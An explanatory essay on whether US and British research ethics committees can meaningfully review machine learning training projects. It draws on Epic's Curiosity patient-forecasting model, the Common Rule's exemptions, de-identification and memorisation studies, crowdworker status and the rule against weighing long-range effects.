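# Can research ethics committees meaningfully review machine learning training projects?

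## What research ethics committees do and what a training project involves

A research ethics committee is a group that must approve certain research on human beings before it starts. Universities, hospitals and some companies run these committees, which are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States. Their job is to protect the people who take part in studies. Machine learning makes that job harder to define, because researchers can now build a model from the records of millions of people who never joined a study.

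*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that forecasts what will happen next to a patient. Epic Systems, an American company that supplies hospitals with software for medical records, trained it on Cosmos, a pool of records covering more than 300 million patients, about 49 million of them under 18. The records are a by-product of the patients' care and are de-identified, meaning that they lack names and other direct identifiers.

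Whether an ethics committee could usefully review a project like that depends on what committees are able to do and which stages of making a model can hurt someone.

### Where committees came from and what they can do

Research ethics committees grew out of scandals in medical research. After the Second World War, judges at Nuremberg tried doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Their verdict included a code for permissible experiments that centred on voluntary consent. The best-known American case is the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed about 600 Black men, 399 of them with syphilis, for 40 years. The researchers deceived the men about the study and withheld effective treatment long after other patients could get it.

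Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required board approval for human research funded by the federal health department and created a commission to identify the underlying ethical principles. The commission's *Belmont Report* of 1979, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes, sets out three. Respect for persons means, above all, asking people for informed consent. Beneficence means minimizing harm and making sure the benefits justify the remaining risk. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research, and the commissioners were thinking of the poor ward patients and prisoners earlier researchers had relied on.

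In 1991 US federal agencies adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule, and a revised version has applied to new research since January 2019. The commentator Allison Gill (2026), who opposes the plan, reported in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* that HHS is preparing to change the rule again. In Britain, ethics committees began working informally in the National Health Service around 1966 and gained formal status only in 1991, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a study of ethics review for AI research.

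In the United States, the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2021) requires a board to have at least five members, including one who is mainly a scientist, one who is not, and one with no other tie to the institution. The board may call in outside experts, but they cannot vote. British committees are often larger. The Health Research Authority, which oversees those in the health service, recommends 18 members, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found that members are generally unpaid.

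A board has strong formal powers. It can approve a project, require changes or refuse it, and no dean or hospital director may overrule a refusal. It can send someone to observe the research, and it can later suspend or end its approval if the researchers have departed from its requirements or the study has become associated with unexpected serious harm to its subjects.

The board's power over a project depends on the level of review. Some projects fall outside the rule because no federal agency funds or regulates them, or because they involve no human subjects as the rule defines the term. Others involve human subjects but are exempt because they fall into listed categories, which include many surveys and some research on existing records. Exempt projects get at most a limited check by a board. Expedited review is for listed kinds of research with no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk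 of daily life or a routine medical examination. The chair or one or more experienced members review the project and can ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it. Full review takes place at a meeting with a majority of members present, and approval requires a majority vote of those present.

A board can also waive the requirement for consent. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research must pose no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the study must be impracticable without the waiver. A population-scale project will rarely struggle to meet the last condition, because researchers cannot feasibly contact a hundred million patients to ask for consent.

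### The stages of a training project

A training project covers every stage of making and using a model, from data collection to eventual use by other people. Different people are exposed to risk at different stages.

The training project begins with assembling the data. Cosmos drew on 310 health systems in August 2025, when *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) described Comet, an earlier family of Epic models. Epic links each patient's records across those systems, and its engineers then turn every chart into a sequence of coded events, such as a diagnosis, a prescription, a laboratory result or a gap of six months. The people most clearly at risk are those in the data. Removing names does not guarantee anonymity, because an unusual run of illnesses and dates may fit only one person, whom somebody with access to the records and a little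 outside knowledge might identify.

The engineers' choices at this stage also affect how well the model will serve particular patients. Epic's previous model covered only the 10,000 most common medical procedures. For the new one, Nagarathnam and colleagues included every procedure with at least 10,000 instances in the data, which added stem cell transplants. Before that, a transplant patient's coded history omitted the transplant. Other gaps come from the records themselves. Hospitals consistently record deaths that happen on their premises, but they may never learn that a patient died at home.

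Many projects also pay workers to label data, for instance by outlining tumours on scans or rating a chatbot's answers. Curiosity's developers did not need labellers, because the right answer at each step is the next event in the chart. Labellers may be badly paid or spend their days looking at disturbing material. The World Health Organization's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) includes their treatment among the things researchers should attend to.

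A computer then trains the model by repeatedly predicting the next event in a patient's chart, comparing the prediction with what happened and slightly adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Curiosity has about 4.3 billion parameters, and its developers trained it in two phases, the second with longer stretches of each patient's history. Training involves no contact with patients, but the danger is that the finished model retains traces of individual records, which a determined user could extract. Deleting a patient's chart from the database afterwards would not remove those traces.

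Developers often add fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that fits a general model to one job, such as predicting which of a hospital's patients will soon be readmitted. The people at risk from this stage are those the job concerns, in this case the patients. If the hospital used to give some patients less care than they needed, a model fine-tuned on its records may treat that level of care as normal for them.

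Waxler and colleagues tested Epic's Comet models on 78 tasks, from diagnosis to hospital operations, without fine-tuning them for any. The models generally matched or beat those built for a single task, though they did worse on outcomes for patients with high cholesterol. Someone has to name a purpose when fine-tuning a model, but a general model can go into service without one, so a committee reviewing the training plan may find no definite list of uses to assess.

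Testing usually means running the model on records that the developers kept out of training. No one's treatment changes, so the risk is that the test will miss a flaw in the model. Nagarathnam and colleagues measured how well Curiosity ranks patients by their chance of an event, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For sickle cell crises, which are painful attacks caused by sickle cell disease, it scored 0.915 in adults and between 0.820 and 0.847 in children. A children's clinic that knew only the adult figure would trust the forecasts too much. The developers say that performance across subgroups of patients needs further checking. Testing starts to resemble a conventional medical study once doctors see the forecasts while treating patients.

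How a developer releases a model determines who can use it and whether the developer can later withdraw access. Since February 2026, Epic has offered the earlier Curiosity models to researchers at organisations that participate in Cosmos, and it could in principle withdraw their access. Developers lose that option when they post a model for anyone to download.

Reuse is the hardest stage to foresee, and it perhaps affects the most people. These include every patient whose doctor consults the model, whether or not the model was trained on that patient's records. Reuse can also affect whole groups. If an insurer obtained a model that forecasts illness and used it to raise prices for people with a certain history, everyone with that history would pay more, including people who had never been in any database. This is group harm, and keeping records confidential does not prevent it. Society at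 large can be affected too. If most hospitals in a country planned their beds and staff around one model, its errors would affect all of them at once.

### Why a drug trial is easier to review

In a drug trial, the researchers enrol the people at risk, know who they are and ask for their consent first. The Common Rule requires researchers to tell volunteers, among other things, the purpose of the study, the foreseeable risks, whom to contact if they are injured and that they can leave at any time without penalty. If the drug makes volunteers ill, the researchers can notice and the ethics board can suspend the trial.

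Drug trials also affect people outside them, since patients will take the drug if it succeeds. But a medicines regulator examines the results before those patients can buy the drug, so the committee can concentrate on the volunteers. Whether anyone does a similar check on a trained model depends on what people use it for, and there may be little time to do one. The Ada Lovelace Institute traced the history of software that generates images from text and found that less than a year passed between the first research papers and the first commercial products.

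Sometimes a single project contains both situations. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* presents Delphi-2M, a disease-forecasting model trained on data from UK Biobank, a research collection whose participants all gave written consent and could withdraw at any time. Its developers then tested the model on data from the Danish National Patient Registry, which records hospital care across the country. They could cite consent and a committee's approval for using the British data, but cited data protection law for the Danish data.

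### Four tests of a meaningful review

For a committee's review to protect people from the harms of a training project, four things have to be true.

A company that uses its own money and data may have no duty to submit a training project to an ethics committee. Even a federally funded project may not require review, because the Common Rule covers research in which investigators interact with people or use their identifiable private information, and a project that uses de-identified records may do neither.

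The committee must be allowed to weigh the harms that matter. The Belmont Report counts families and society among those research can put at risk, although it normally gives special weight to the immediate subject. American boards have a narrower remit, because under the Common Rule they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained.

Its members must also be able to judge those harms. To review Curiosity properly, a member would have to estimate how easily an outsider could re-identify a chart, and recognize that a model that scores well on adults may not score well on children. But a five-member board can meet every membership rule without including anyone who has trained a model.

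Finally, the committee has to be able to change what happens. Committees traditionally review a project once, before it begins. American boards review studies that needed full review at least yearly, but unless the board decides otherwise, this duty ends when all that remains is data analysis or the collection of follow-up data from ordinary care. A drug trial reaches that stage near its end, whereas a project that trains a model on existing records is data analysis from the first day. The power to suspend a project is also of limited help, because it depends on a breach of the board's requirements or serious harm to subjects, and a patient misdiagnosed with the model's help two years later does not count as a subject.

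A review that falls short in one of these respects can still do some good. For example, a committee with no say over how people use a model may well insist on better data security, which benefits the people whose data the project uses.

Still, a project can do well on one test and badly on another. The Ada Lovelace Institute's list of controversial studies that passed institutional ethics review includes image recognition software whose makers claimed it could identify homosexuality. That project reached a committee, so it met the first condition. But much of the danger of such software is to gay people whose photographs a hostile government or employer might run through it, and most of them have no connection with the study. According to the institute, committees normally ask how researchers treat their subjects, and risks to anyone else fall outside their remit. A committee could therefore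 have carefully checked the consent arrangements and the storage of the photographs without considering that danger.

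## Which training projects a US board reviews

Six questions in the Common Rule determine whether a US board must approve a training project and whether the people in the data must consent. The researchers or an administrator at their institution usually answer the early ones before any board meets, and a single answer can mean that the project needs no board review.

### The questions in order

The rule applies only to research, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A hospital that counts last month's falls to schedule more nurses is learning only about itself, so it is not doing research. Collecting data to train or validate an algorithm generally is research, according to *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) by the Secretary's Advisory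 Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel that advised the US health secretary. Some people have argued otherwise, but the committee agreed with them only about algorithms that will never run on anything but the original dataset. It considers developers who intend to apply a model to other people, or to data not yet collected, to be doing the same thing as makers of diagnostic tests, and thinks they should face the same oversight.

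By that standard, almost any model worth training counts as research, including one that a hospital builds for its own future patients. But SACHRP's advice was not binding, and a hospital may still call such a project quality improvement. The agencies behind the Common Rule proposed classifying some quality-improvement work as "not research" but dropped the idea, according to HHS's 2017 explanation of the revised rule. Institutions therefore decide case by case. The rule does exclude a few specific activities, including public health surveillance, national security operations and data analysis solely for criminal investigations.

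Whether the Common Rule applies also depends on who is paying. The rule covers research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation by any Federal department or agency". In practice that mostly means a federal grant or contract, though some institutions have agreed to follow the rule more widely. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate human-subject rules for studies of the products it regulates, and these can apply to a study with no federal money. In 2017 the agencies considered extending the Common Rule to clinical trials it did not yet cover, but decided the idea needed more thought. Since they did not extend it to trials on patients, they were very unlikely to extend it to privately funded model training.

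A covered project must also involve a human subject, meaning a living individual about whom the researcher obtains information. Dead patients do not count, even if their records are sensitive. A living person becomes a subject if the researcher either interacts with them and uses the resulting information, or "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information" about them. Projects that train on existing records can involve human subjects only in the second way.

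SACHRP concluded that the drafters did not intend the words "about whom" to make researchers ask whether identifiable information is really "about" its owner, which would only complicate decisions about exemptions. A narrower reading might exclude a good deal of machine learning, including the example SACHRP considered, in which a team scrapes photographs to model human faces in general and has no interest in any particular person in them.

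It matters much more whether the information is private and identifiable. Under the regulation, private information includes anything a person provides for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. Information is identifiable if the person's identity "is or may readily be ascertained by the investigator". The word "readily" excludes re-identification that would take real work. The definition also focuses on what the investigator can ascertain, although the person most likely to recognise a patient may be someone who uses the finished model.

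Research that involves identifiable private information may still be exempt. For secondary use, section 46.104(d)(4) of the rule lists four grounds, and a project needs only one:

- The information is publicly available.
- The researcher records it in a form that does not readily reveal identities, and undertakes not to contact or re-identify anyone.
- The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on the privacy of medical records, already regulates the researcher's use of it.
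- A federal agency collected it for some purpose other than research and keeps it under federal privacy statutes.

None of these four requires even a limited check by a board.

Finally, the board decides whether the researchers can go ahead without consent. To allow this, it must find that the research poses minimal risk, that asking for consent is impracticable, and that the work could not practicably be done without identifiable information. The last condition gives the board some leverage, since it can ask why nobody removed the names first. Institutions may also ask people for broad consent, a general agreement to unspecified future research. If someone refuses, no board can later waive consent for that person's identifiable data, so a hospital can keep the option of a waiver for everyone by never asking.

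SACHRP expected AI research that got this far to receive a waiver and qualify for expedited review. It reasoned that collecting and using data is now part of everyday life, and the rule measures minimal risk against the risks of everyday life. So the more data companies collect about people, the easier it becomes to call research on such data minimal risk.

### Four projects

Suppose a hospital with a federal grant fine-tunes a language model on clinical notes that still carry patients' names. This is research on living people that uses private, identifiable information, but the Common Rule exempts it because HIPAA regulates the hospital's use of its own records. As the Congressional Research Service explains, HIPAA generally requires each patient's authorization for research use unless an IRB or an equivalent privacy board waives it. A board may therefore see the project, but its task would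 be to decide whether the hospital can use the records without permission. The Common Rule does not require it to weigh the risks of the research against its benefits. If the hospital classes the work as part of its own operations, HIPAA does not require authorization.

If the hospital removes the identifiers before giving the notes to a research team, the team cannot readily tell who the patients are. The project then has no human subjects, so it falls outside the review rules before the question of an exemption comes up. If team members instead open the original notes and copy out a version without names, they have handled identifiable information and need the exemption for data recorded without identifiers, but a board still doesn't have to approve the training.

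A university lab with a federal grant that scrapes public posts or photographs can argue that the information is not private. The people in them may be identifiable by name and face, but someone who posts on an open website can hardly expect the material to stay out of public view. If anyone disputes that, the lab can argue that the information is publicly available and therefore exempt. Posts in members-only groups are harder to classify, and institutions could reasonably disagree about them. SACHRP doubted that the line between public and private still matches what people care about, since taking part in ordinary social life now requires them to share things they once kept to themselves.

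The Common Rule does not cover a company that trains a general model with its own money, because of how the work is funded. This is true even if the company trains on named, private records, although other laws might stop it from getting them. A federal grant to a university partner, or an FDA-regulated study of the finished product, could bring part of the work under review. Some companies run their own ethics boards, which the rule does not require.

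A training project still needs a board's review only in unusual circumstances. One example is a university lab that HIPAA does not cover, working on a federal grant with a hospital's clinical notes that include patients' names. The lab cannot use the HIPAA exemption, which applies only where HIPAA regulates the researcher's own use of the data. If the lab keeps the names, it needs a board's approval, probably through expedited review and with a waiver of consent. The hospital in the first example could train the same model on the same notes without that approval.

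### What SACHRP concluded

SACHRP knew the rule worked this way. In the first version of its advice, which HHS dates to July 2022, the committee wrote that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants. Researchers were relying on exemptions not designed for such large datasets, and the regulations left boards hardly any "wiggle room" to decide whether the rule applied.

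In the revised version of October 2022, SACHRP added that patients have to let a hospital collect their medical information in order to get treated, so they never really chose to supply it for research. Removing names protects them less than it used to, because people can now combine datasets. Some technical methods give a much stronger guarantee of anonymity, but they are complex and often make the data less useful. SACHRP thought researchers were unlikely to adopt them unless regulators required it.

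A model can also combine many sources and infer things about people that they never disclosed, without anyone learning their names. SACHRP asked the health secretary whether researchers could use this to create "virtual subjects", detailed enough to study like real people but outside the regulations. It gave no example of a project that had done so, but the concern is fair, because someone whose pregnancy or mental illness a model has inferred may feel just as exposed as someone whose chart a researcher has read.

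SACHRP also had concerns about harm to groups, which involve a different part of the rule. On identifiability, it urged the secretary to carry out a review that the rule already requires. Agencies must re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" within a year of the revision and at least every four years after that, and in October 2022 the committee called this "overdue".

### How far removing names protects people

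In two of the four projects above, the need for review depends largely on names and other identifiers. If the hospital's notes count as de-identified, there is no human subject and nothing to review. But clinical notes are hard to de-identify. HIPAA's simplest standard lists 18 kinds of identifier, which software has to find in hastily written text. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), one neural network trained on a standard set of notes found only 39% of the names in a different collection of nursing notes, while simple dictionary tools found 97%. A board told only that the notes were "de-identified" would not know which kind of tool the hospital had used.

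Some details identify people without being names or numbers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) gives the example of a child with cancer, who can be identified by the combination of a named specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of service. HIPAA has a catch-all category that covers such details, but the study found that de-identification software missed some of them. The hand-marked answer keys that developers use to score the software also missed some, so a tool could score well and still leave them in.

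A model may also reproduce parts of its training data. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) adapts a definition from research on language models. A passage is extractable if the model produces it when given the text that preceded it in the training data. In a patient's record, the preceding text is the earlier medical history, and the passage might be a psychiatric diagnosis.

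*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines models fine-tuned for tasks such as classifying notes or planning follow-up care. These models can memorize personal details that appear only in the notes they read, not in the answers they are trained to give. The researchers mainly tested this by prompting a model with the real text that preceded a detail. This attack gives roughly a lower bound on what an attacker could extract, but it requires the attacker to have that text. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) criticizes earlier work for mostly assuming that the attacker already held part of the patient's note. Some of what a model repeats is also boilerplate that appears in thousands of notes and identifies nobody.

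The best evidence on the other side comes from *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), which tests a model that, like Curiosity, predicts a patient's next medical event. The researchers gave the model part of a patient's history and had it reconstruct the rest. It did better with more history, but hardly better for patients in its training data than for patients outside it, so it was mostly drawing on general medical patterns. The researchers also planted canaries, random labels attached to particular patients that medical knowledge could not predict. The model retained a weak trace of these labels, detectable across the group of patients. The researchers found no reliable way to reconstruct an individual's record, but they tried only certain attacks and left open how model size and longer training change the result.

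This evidence suggests that models trained on coded events are safer than language models fine-tuned on free text, and that de-identified data can carry risk, although not every model leaks patient records. The Common Rule is poorly suited to assessing this risk because institutions classify a project by the form of its data before training begins, when nobody can yet measure what the model will retain.

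The word "generates" in the definition of a human subject may not solve this problem. The agencies added it in the 2017 revision, and SACHRP welcomed it for recognizing that harmless-looking datasets can identify people in combination. But HHS explained at the time that researchers do not possess identifiable information merely because a technique could identify someone; they have to apply it. By the same logic, a lab that trains a model on de-identified notes has generated nothing identifiable until somebody extracts a name from the model. This creates a bad incentive, because a lab that attacks its own model and finds leaks may then be doing human subjects research without approval, while a lab that never looks stays outside the rule. HHS was not discussing trained models, however, so a board could read "generates" more broadly.

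The word "private" fits inferences even less well. Suppose a lab's model predicts from someone's public posts that the person is depressed. The prediction concerns a named individual and is hardly public. Yet the rule describes private information as behaviour in an unobserved setting or facts that the person provided, and a prediction is neither. But the definition lists only what private information "includes", so a board might still count the prediction.

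Agencies could settle such cases without rewriting the definition. The rule requires them to keep a public list of techniques that produce identifiable information, and HHS expected whole genome sequencing to be among the first candidates. If agencies listed some kinds of model training, projects using those kinds would need consent or a board's waiver.

### The people who label the data

Crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for small paid tasks, raise the human-subject question in another way, because researchers deal with them directly. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, cite a count of 703 papers published at leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020 that used crowdworkers. Only 14 mentioned review or exemption by an IRB. This suggests that few researchers thought the question worth mentioning,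 but it does not prove that the other 689 papers broke the rule, since many may not have needed review.

Kaushik and colleagues distinguish information *about* a worker from information that only comes *from* one. In one study, the workers were plainly subjects because researchers asked them to write seven truths and seven plausible lies, recorded their age and gender, and analysed how deception varied with both. A worker who marks the nouns and verbs in a sentence is different, because the researchers want to learn about language. Institutions disagree about such cases. Under Whittier College's guidance, questions about things or policies may not count as human subjects research, while Loyola University's guidance covers almost any interaction that leads to a publication.

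Kaushik and colleagues favour the narrower reading. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks this makes them subjects of their own experiment. A crowdworker who does the same task should have the same status, as extra labour for the research team. Otherwise every laboratory assistant who reports a measurement would be a human subject. This seems right as a reading of the rule, but it means that a worker whom researchers pay to provoke a chatbot into abusive replies may have no ethics board to protect them, however unpleasant the job. Kaushik and colleagues would leave that protection to employment law and workplace safety rules.

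Their more worrying finding is a loophole that may let researchers avoid review by separating data collection from analysis. Some research teams collected text from crowdworkers, trained models on it and released the data with anonymous worker numbers. A second group then used the data to train models that predict which worker wrote a given passage. Neither project may have needed review, because the first teams didn't study the workers and the second group never met them or had their names. A single team doing both parts would have needed review. But a team could even use the loophole on its own by splitting its study into two protocols. Under the first, it would collect everything but analyse only the answers. Under the second, it would remove the names and analyse the workers.

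To close the first gap, the paper proposes adding the word "releases" to the definition, so that anyone who gathers data from people and publishes it in a form others could use to study them would need approval. That would not cover a team that keeps the data to itself, so the paper also proposes that boards judge related studies together. It acknowledges that this would be difficult, because machine learning researchers often decide what to ask only after they have the data, and a board cannot judge questions that nobody has thought of. Neither change would affect the scraped photographs or hospital notes, since nobody interacts with the people in them for research.

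### The case for the present limits

There are good reasons not to send every data analysis to a board. Research on existing records has a long history, and in 2004 SACHRP knew of few if any reported abuses of privacy under the Common Rule's traditional standard for identifiable information. It warned that HIPAA's stricter de-identification requirements were making important studies costly and troublesome. By 2022, the committee was much less comfortable. The 2004 evidence also predates models that can reproduce their training data, and it may miss abuses because patients who never learn that researchers used their charts are unlikely to report them.

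The burden would be considerable. In 2015 the agencies proposed to treat research on any biological sample as human subjects research, even if the sample was not identifiable, and most of the commenters who addressed the idea opposed it. The agencies dropped the proposal in 2017. They said any future proposal should quantify the damage to research, including whether the samples still available would represent the population. They also worried that a wider definition of identifiable information would impose needless consent requirements on work outside the rule. These are mainly objections to requiring consent. A brief review with consent waived would be much less of a burden, and would at least let someone ask how the hospital removed the names.

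The agencies also argued that existing privacy law gives enough protection. The HIPAA exemption exists to avoid regulating the same research twice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group unrelated to Epic Systems, objected in *Federal Agencies Issue New Common Rule Regs, Delay Privacy Safeguards* (2017) that the agencies had delayed both new safeguards and privacy guidance for boards on the ground that existing laws were adequate. The agencies have a point about the hospital that trains on named notes, because HIPAA applies to it. But HIPAA largely stops applying once the hospital has properly de-identified its notes, and it never covered most public posts, so a board reviewing those projects would not be duplicating another regulator's work.

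### Rules and guidance since 2025

As of 4 June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations showed no amendment to the Common Rule's general provisions since June 2018, so the four projects would have left at the same points when the revised rule took effect. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed as an open issue for policymakers whether the rule should apply when researchers use identifiable information to develop AI. The FDA had also not finalized its 2022 proposal to bring its human-subject rules closer to the Common Rule.

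The government has lost much of the staff and advice it would need to interpret the rule for new technology. On 31 March 2025, HHS terminated SACHRP, its advisory committee on human research protections. The consumer group Public Citizen reports that the Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees IRBs and issues guidance to them, fell to about 10 employees that spring, compared with about 40 at full strength.

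The main reform effort aims to speed up clinical trials. In June 2026 HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer, a package that the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes as mostly proposals, draft guidance and voluntary pilots. One part would have a single IRB review each multi-site study that the FDA regulates, as the Common Rule already requires for most federally funded ones. Another would expand the use of real-world data, such as medical records, in research. The firm describes no changes to the meaning of identifiable information or to the exemptions for secondary use. HHS also plans a round-table on IRB reform but had not set a date when the firm wrote.

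## The rule against weighing long-range effects

When a training project does reach a US board, the Common Rule limits which harms the board can consider. Under section 46.111(a)(2), the board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to those subjects and the importance of the knowledge the research may produce. In weighing the risks, the board should leave out "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Most of a model's benefits and harms usually come after the project that made it has ended, so how boards read this exclusion greatly affects which harms they consider.

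### What the words cover

People who run boards disagree about how binding "should not" is. Doerr and Meeder (2022) report in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm* that, in their own experience of research oversight, some professionals treat the sentence as an absolute bar. Others think "should not" is weaker than "cannot" and let their boards consider group harm to a limited extent. The regulation gives this second reading some support, because the same section uses "shall" for the findings a board has to make. But a cautious board is unlikely to consider effects that a federal regulation says it should not consider.

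"Long-range" could refer to time or to the number of steps between the research and the harm. "Applying knowledge" is a little clearer, since it refers to what people do with the results rather than how researchers obtained them. If a thief copies patients' records from the lab's server, the board can count that as a risk of the research, even if the theft happens years later. If an insurer reads the published paper and raises its prices, that looks like an effect of applying knowledge.

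The clause applies even when the person harmed is a research subject. A patient whose records the lab used is a subject, but if the insurer charges that patient more, the harm still comes from someone applying the results.

### Where the clause came from

The national commission that wrote the Belmont Report also wrote the first version of the clause. In its report on IRBs, printed in the Federal Register (1978), the commission advised boards to consider only the risks and benefits that may result from conducting the research, and not the long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy "affecting a segment of the population". The commissioners evidently had harm to groups in mind when they told boards not to weigh it.

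They still thought someone should consider such harm. An institution could do so when deciding whether it wanted the research done there, and the board could advise it. Doerr and Meeder see an apparent conflict between the clause and the Belmont Report, which counts society among those research can put at risk. The commission's division of labour removes much of that conflict, because an institution can weigh harm to society without its ethics board being able to veto research because of it.

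HHS (1981) put the exclusion into its final regulations but left out the advice about the institution. The regulations allowed officials to reject research that a board had approved, and still do. A university can therefore turn down a project because of its likely effect on society, but the rule does not require anyone to consider that effect.

HHS had received more than 500 comments on the commission's report and its own proposals. A few commenters found the exclusion unclear and wanted it deleted, and a few supported it. HHS answered that boards should consider what may result from the "conduct of the research" and not its possible effects on public policy.

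HHS did not explain in that reply why it wanted the exclusion, but other disputes of the time suggest that it was part of a general effort to confine boards to protecting subjects. Commenters complained that boards were unqualified to judge scientific merit and that letting them try could subvert academic freedom. HHS withdrew a requirement that boards review the appropriateness of scientific methods. Some commenters also argued that compulsory review of research without federal money would amount to prior restraint, meaning government control of speech before anyone has spoken. HHS dropped that proposal too and exempted most social science.

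Doerr and Meeder suggest that researchers feared boards would block vital work out of concern for the public good. Their evidence is weak. They quote an interview with Albert Jonsen, a member of the commission, who warned that a stronger section on justice in the Belmont Report might bring back "a community good" as the justification for research. Jonsen seems to have worried that society's interests would again override those of the subjects. That would justify caution about counting benefits to society, but the clause excludes only harms.

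### A strict reading and a narrower one

On the strict reading, a board may not consider what anyone will use a model for. Elisa Hurley, executive director of PRIM&R, an American membership body for people who work in research ethics, reads the current text this way in PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022), though she dislikes the result. She concludes that, on this reading, boards should leave out the risks of both biased algorithms and deliberate misuse. In its July 2022 advice on AI, SACHRP made an experienced guess, without presenting it as a finding, that most boards would agree and would think the clause stops them from protecting groups against profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. Doerr and Meeder wrote in the same year that little was known about how boards apply the clause, and called for a survey.

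SACHRP had itself offered a narrower reading four months earlier. Its *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) treats the clause as excluding only harms that are speculative and depend on a chain of later events. The test is "causal proximity", or how directly a harm stems from the research. Under this test, a board can consider harm that follows directly from a study's design, conduct or publication, even if the people harmed are not subjects.

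SACHRP's main example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with juvenile records. The results could stigmatize the family of any teenager with a record. SACHRP considered that a direct effect, which researchers might reduce by changing the study or announcing the results carefully. If officials later used the results to justify watching such families or forcing them into boot camps, that harm would be too remote for the board to consider.

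The line is hard to apply, and SACHRP applied it inconsistently. It classed the denial of life insurance to relatives of people in a suicide study as remote, but its list of risks to non-subjects includes insurance discrimination against relatives of people in a study of dementia genes. The list also includes the risk that a study of whether credit scores predict academic and professional performance could worsen discrimination against low-income applicants for medical training. That would happen only if the people choosing trainees began to use credit scores. A board could cite SACHRP to justify either counting or ignoring such harms, even though these cases most resemble the misuse of a predictive model.

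Besides relying on the clause, SACHRP pointed out that the Common Rule already requires institutions to report unexpected problems involving risks "to subjects or others", and that no part of the rule forbids a board from considering people who are not subjects. It also noted that the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who were not subjects of the Tuskegee study but had probably caught syphilis as a result of it.

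The committee therefore recommended that boards identify risks to non-subjects and try to minimize them. Boards would consider how probable, serious, foreseeable and direct a harm is, and would rely on other committees, such as those for radiation or biological safety, when those committees have more expertise. Boards would address a risk to non-subjects only if it was greater than minimal.

The advice helps less with training projects than it might seem to. SACHRP acknowledged that research on data that cannot identify anyone may still harm groups, but boards do not review such research. The committee left the problem to sponsors, institutions, researchers and journal editors. The threshold could also confuse boards, because the formal recommendation concerns the size of the risk to non-subjects, but elsewhere SACHRP tells boards to focus on studies of greater than minimal risk. A board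 that looked only at a study's official risk category would skip almost every training project, since SACHRP expected AI research on existing data to pose minimal risk to its subjects.

### Whether a trained model is "knowledge gained"

The Common Rule does not define knowledge, and its drafters were thinking of findings that other people might act on. A trained model is harder to classify. It is something like a finding because its parameters record patterns in the data, but a hospital can run it without understanding any of those patterns.

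There is a decent argument for calling the model knowledge. The project counts as research only because it aims to produce generalizable knowledge, and the model is its main product. If the model is knowledge, running it on a new patient applies that knowledge, and the board should not count the long-range effects of doing so.

The comparison with a drug trial suggests a different answer. A trial produces knowledge about a drug, but the drug itself is a product. Similarly, a training project may establish how accurately software can predict an illness from prescriptions, but the model that makes the predictions is a product. If so, harm from using the model is not an effect of applying knowledge, and the clause does not cover it.

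The board still could not count everything that happens afterwards. The 1981 regulations limited boards to considering risks that may result from the research. Researchers post a model online themselves, often as a planned step of the project, so the immediate consequences of posting it fit that description fairly well. It is much less natural to say that the research caused a harm if another company altered the model and sold it to a hospital five years later.

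It seems better to treat a released model as a product. Someone who reads that prescriptions predict an illness still has to collect data and build a model before using the discovery against anyone. Downloading the finished model removes most of that work. This view would also let a board restrict a model's release without preventing the researchers from publishing their findings. But the rule was written long before such models existed, and a board could reasonably reject this reading of it.

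### One model under each reading

Suppose a university lab that is not covered by HIPAA has a federal grant and obtains named records of appointments, prescriptions and blood tests from clinics in one city. It trains a model to predict which patients are dependent on alcohol, including those who have never told a doctor. The lab plans to publish the predicted rates for each neighbourhood and post the model online. Because the lab keeps the patients' names, the project needs a board's approval.

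Under either reading, the board can consider the risk that the model will reveal a patient's records. The patient is a subject, and a leak would not depend on anyone applying the study's findings. The board could require the lab to test for leaks before releasing the model.

Publishing the neighbourhood figures could stigmatize everyone who lives in the worst-ranked area. A board that reads the clause strictly would probably exclude this harm because it falls on a group. SACHRP reads the clause as covering it, and its examples include a study of alcohol use in an identifiable community. The board could ask the lab to remove the neighbourhood names or to talk to residents before publishing.

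An employer might also download the model and use it to reject job applicants. The strict reading excludes this harm. SACHRP's reading gives no clear answer, because the employer's decision comes between the research and the harm, as an insurer's does in the suicide study and a training programme's does in the credit score study. The case for counting the harm would be stronger if the lab had arranged for an employer to test the model during the project. If the board regards the model as a product, it can also treat the open release as part of the research and ask the lab to share the model only with researchers who agree not to use it to screen individuals.

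Finally, a state might pass a law allowing courts to use the predictions in custody cases. The board cannot count this effect under either reading, because the rule gives effects on public policy as an example of what to exclude.

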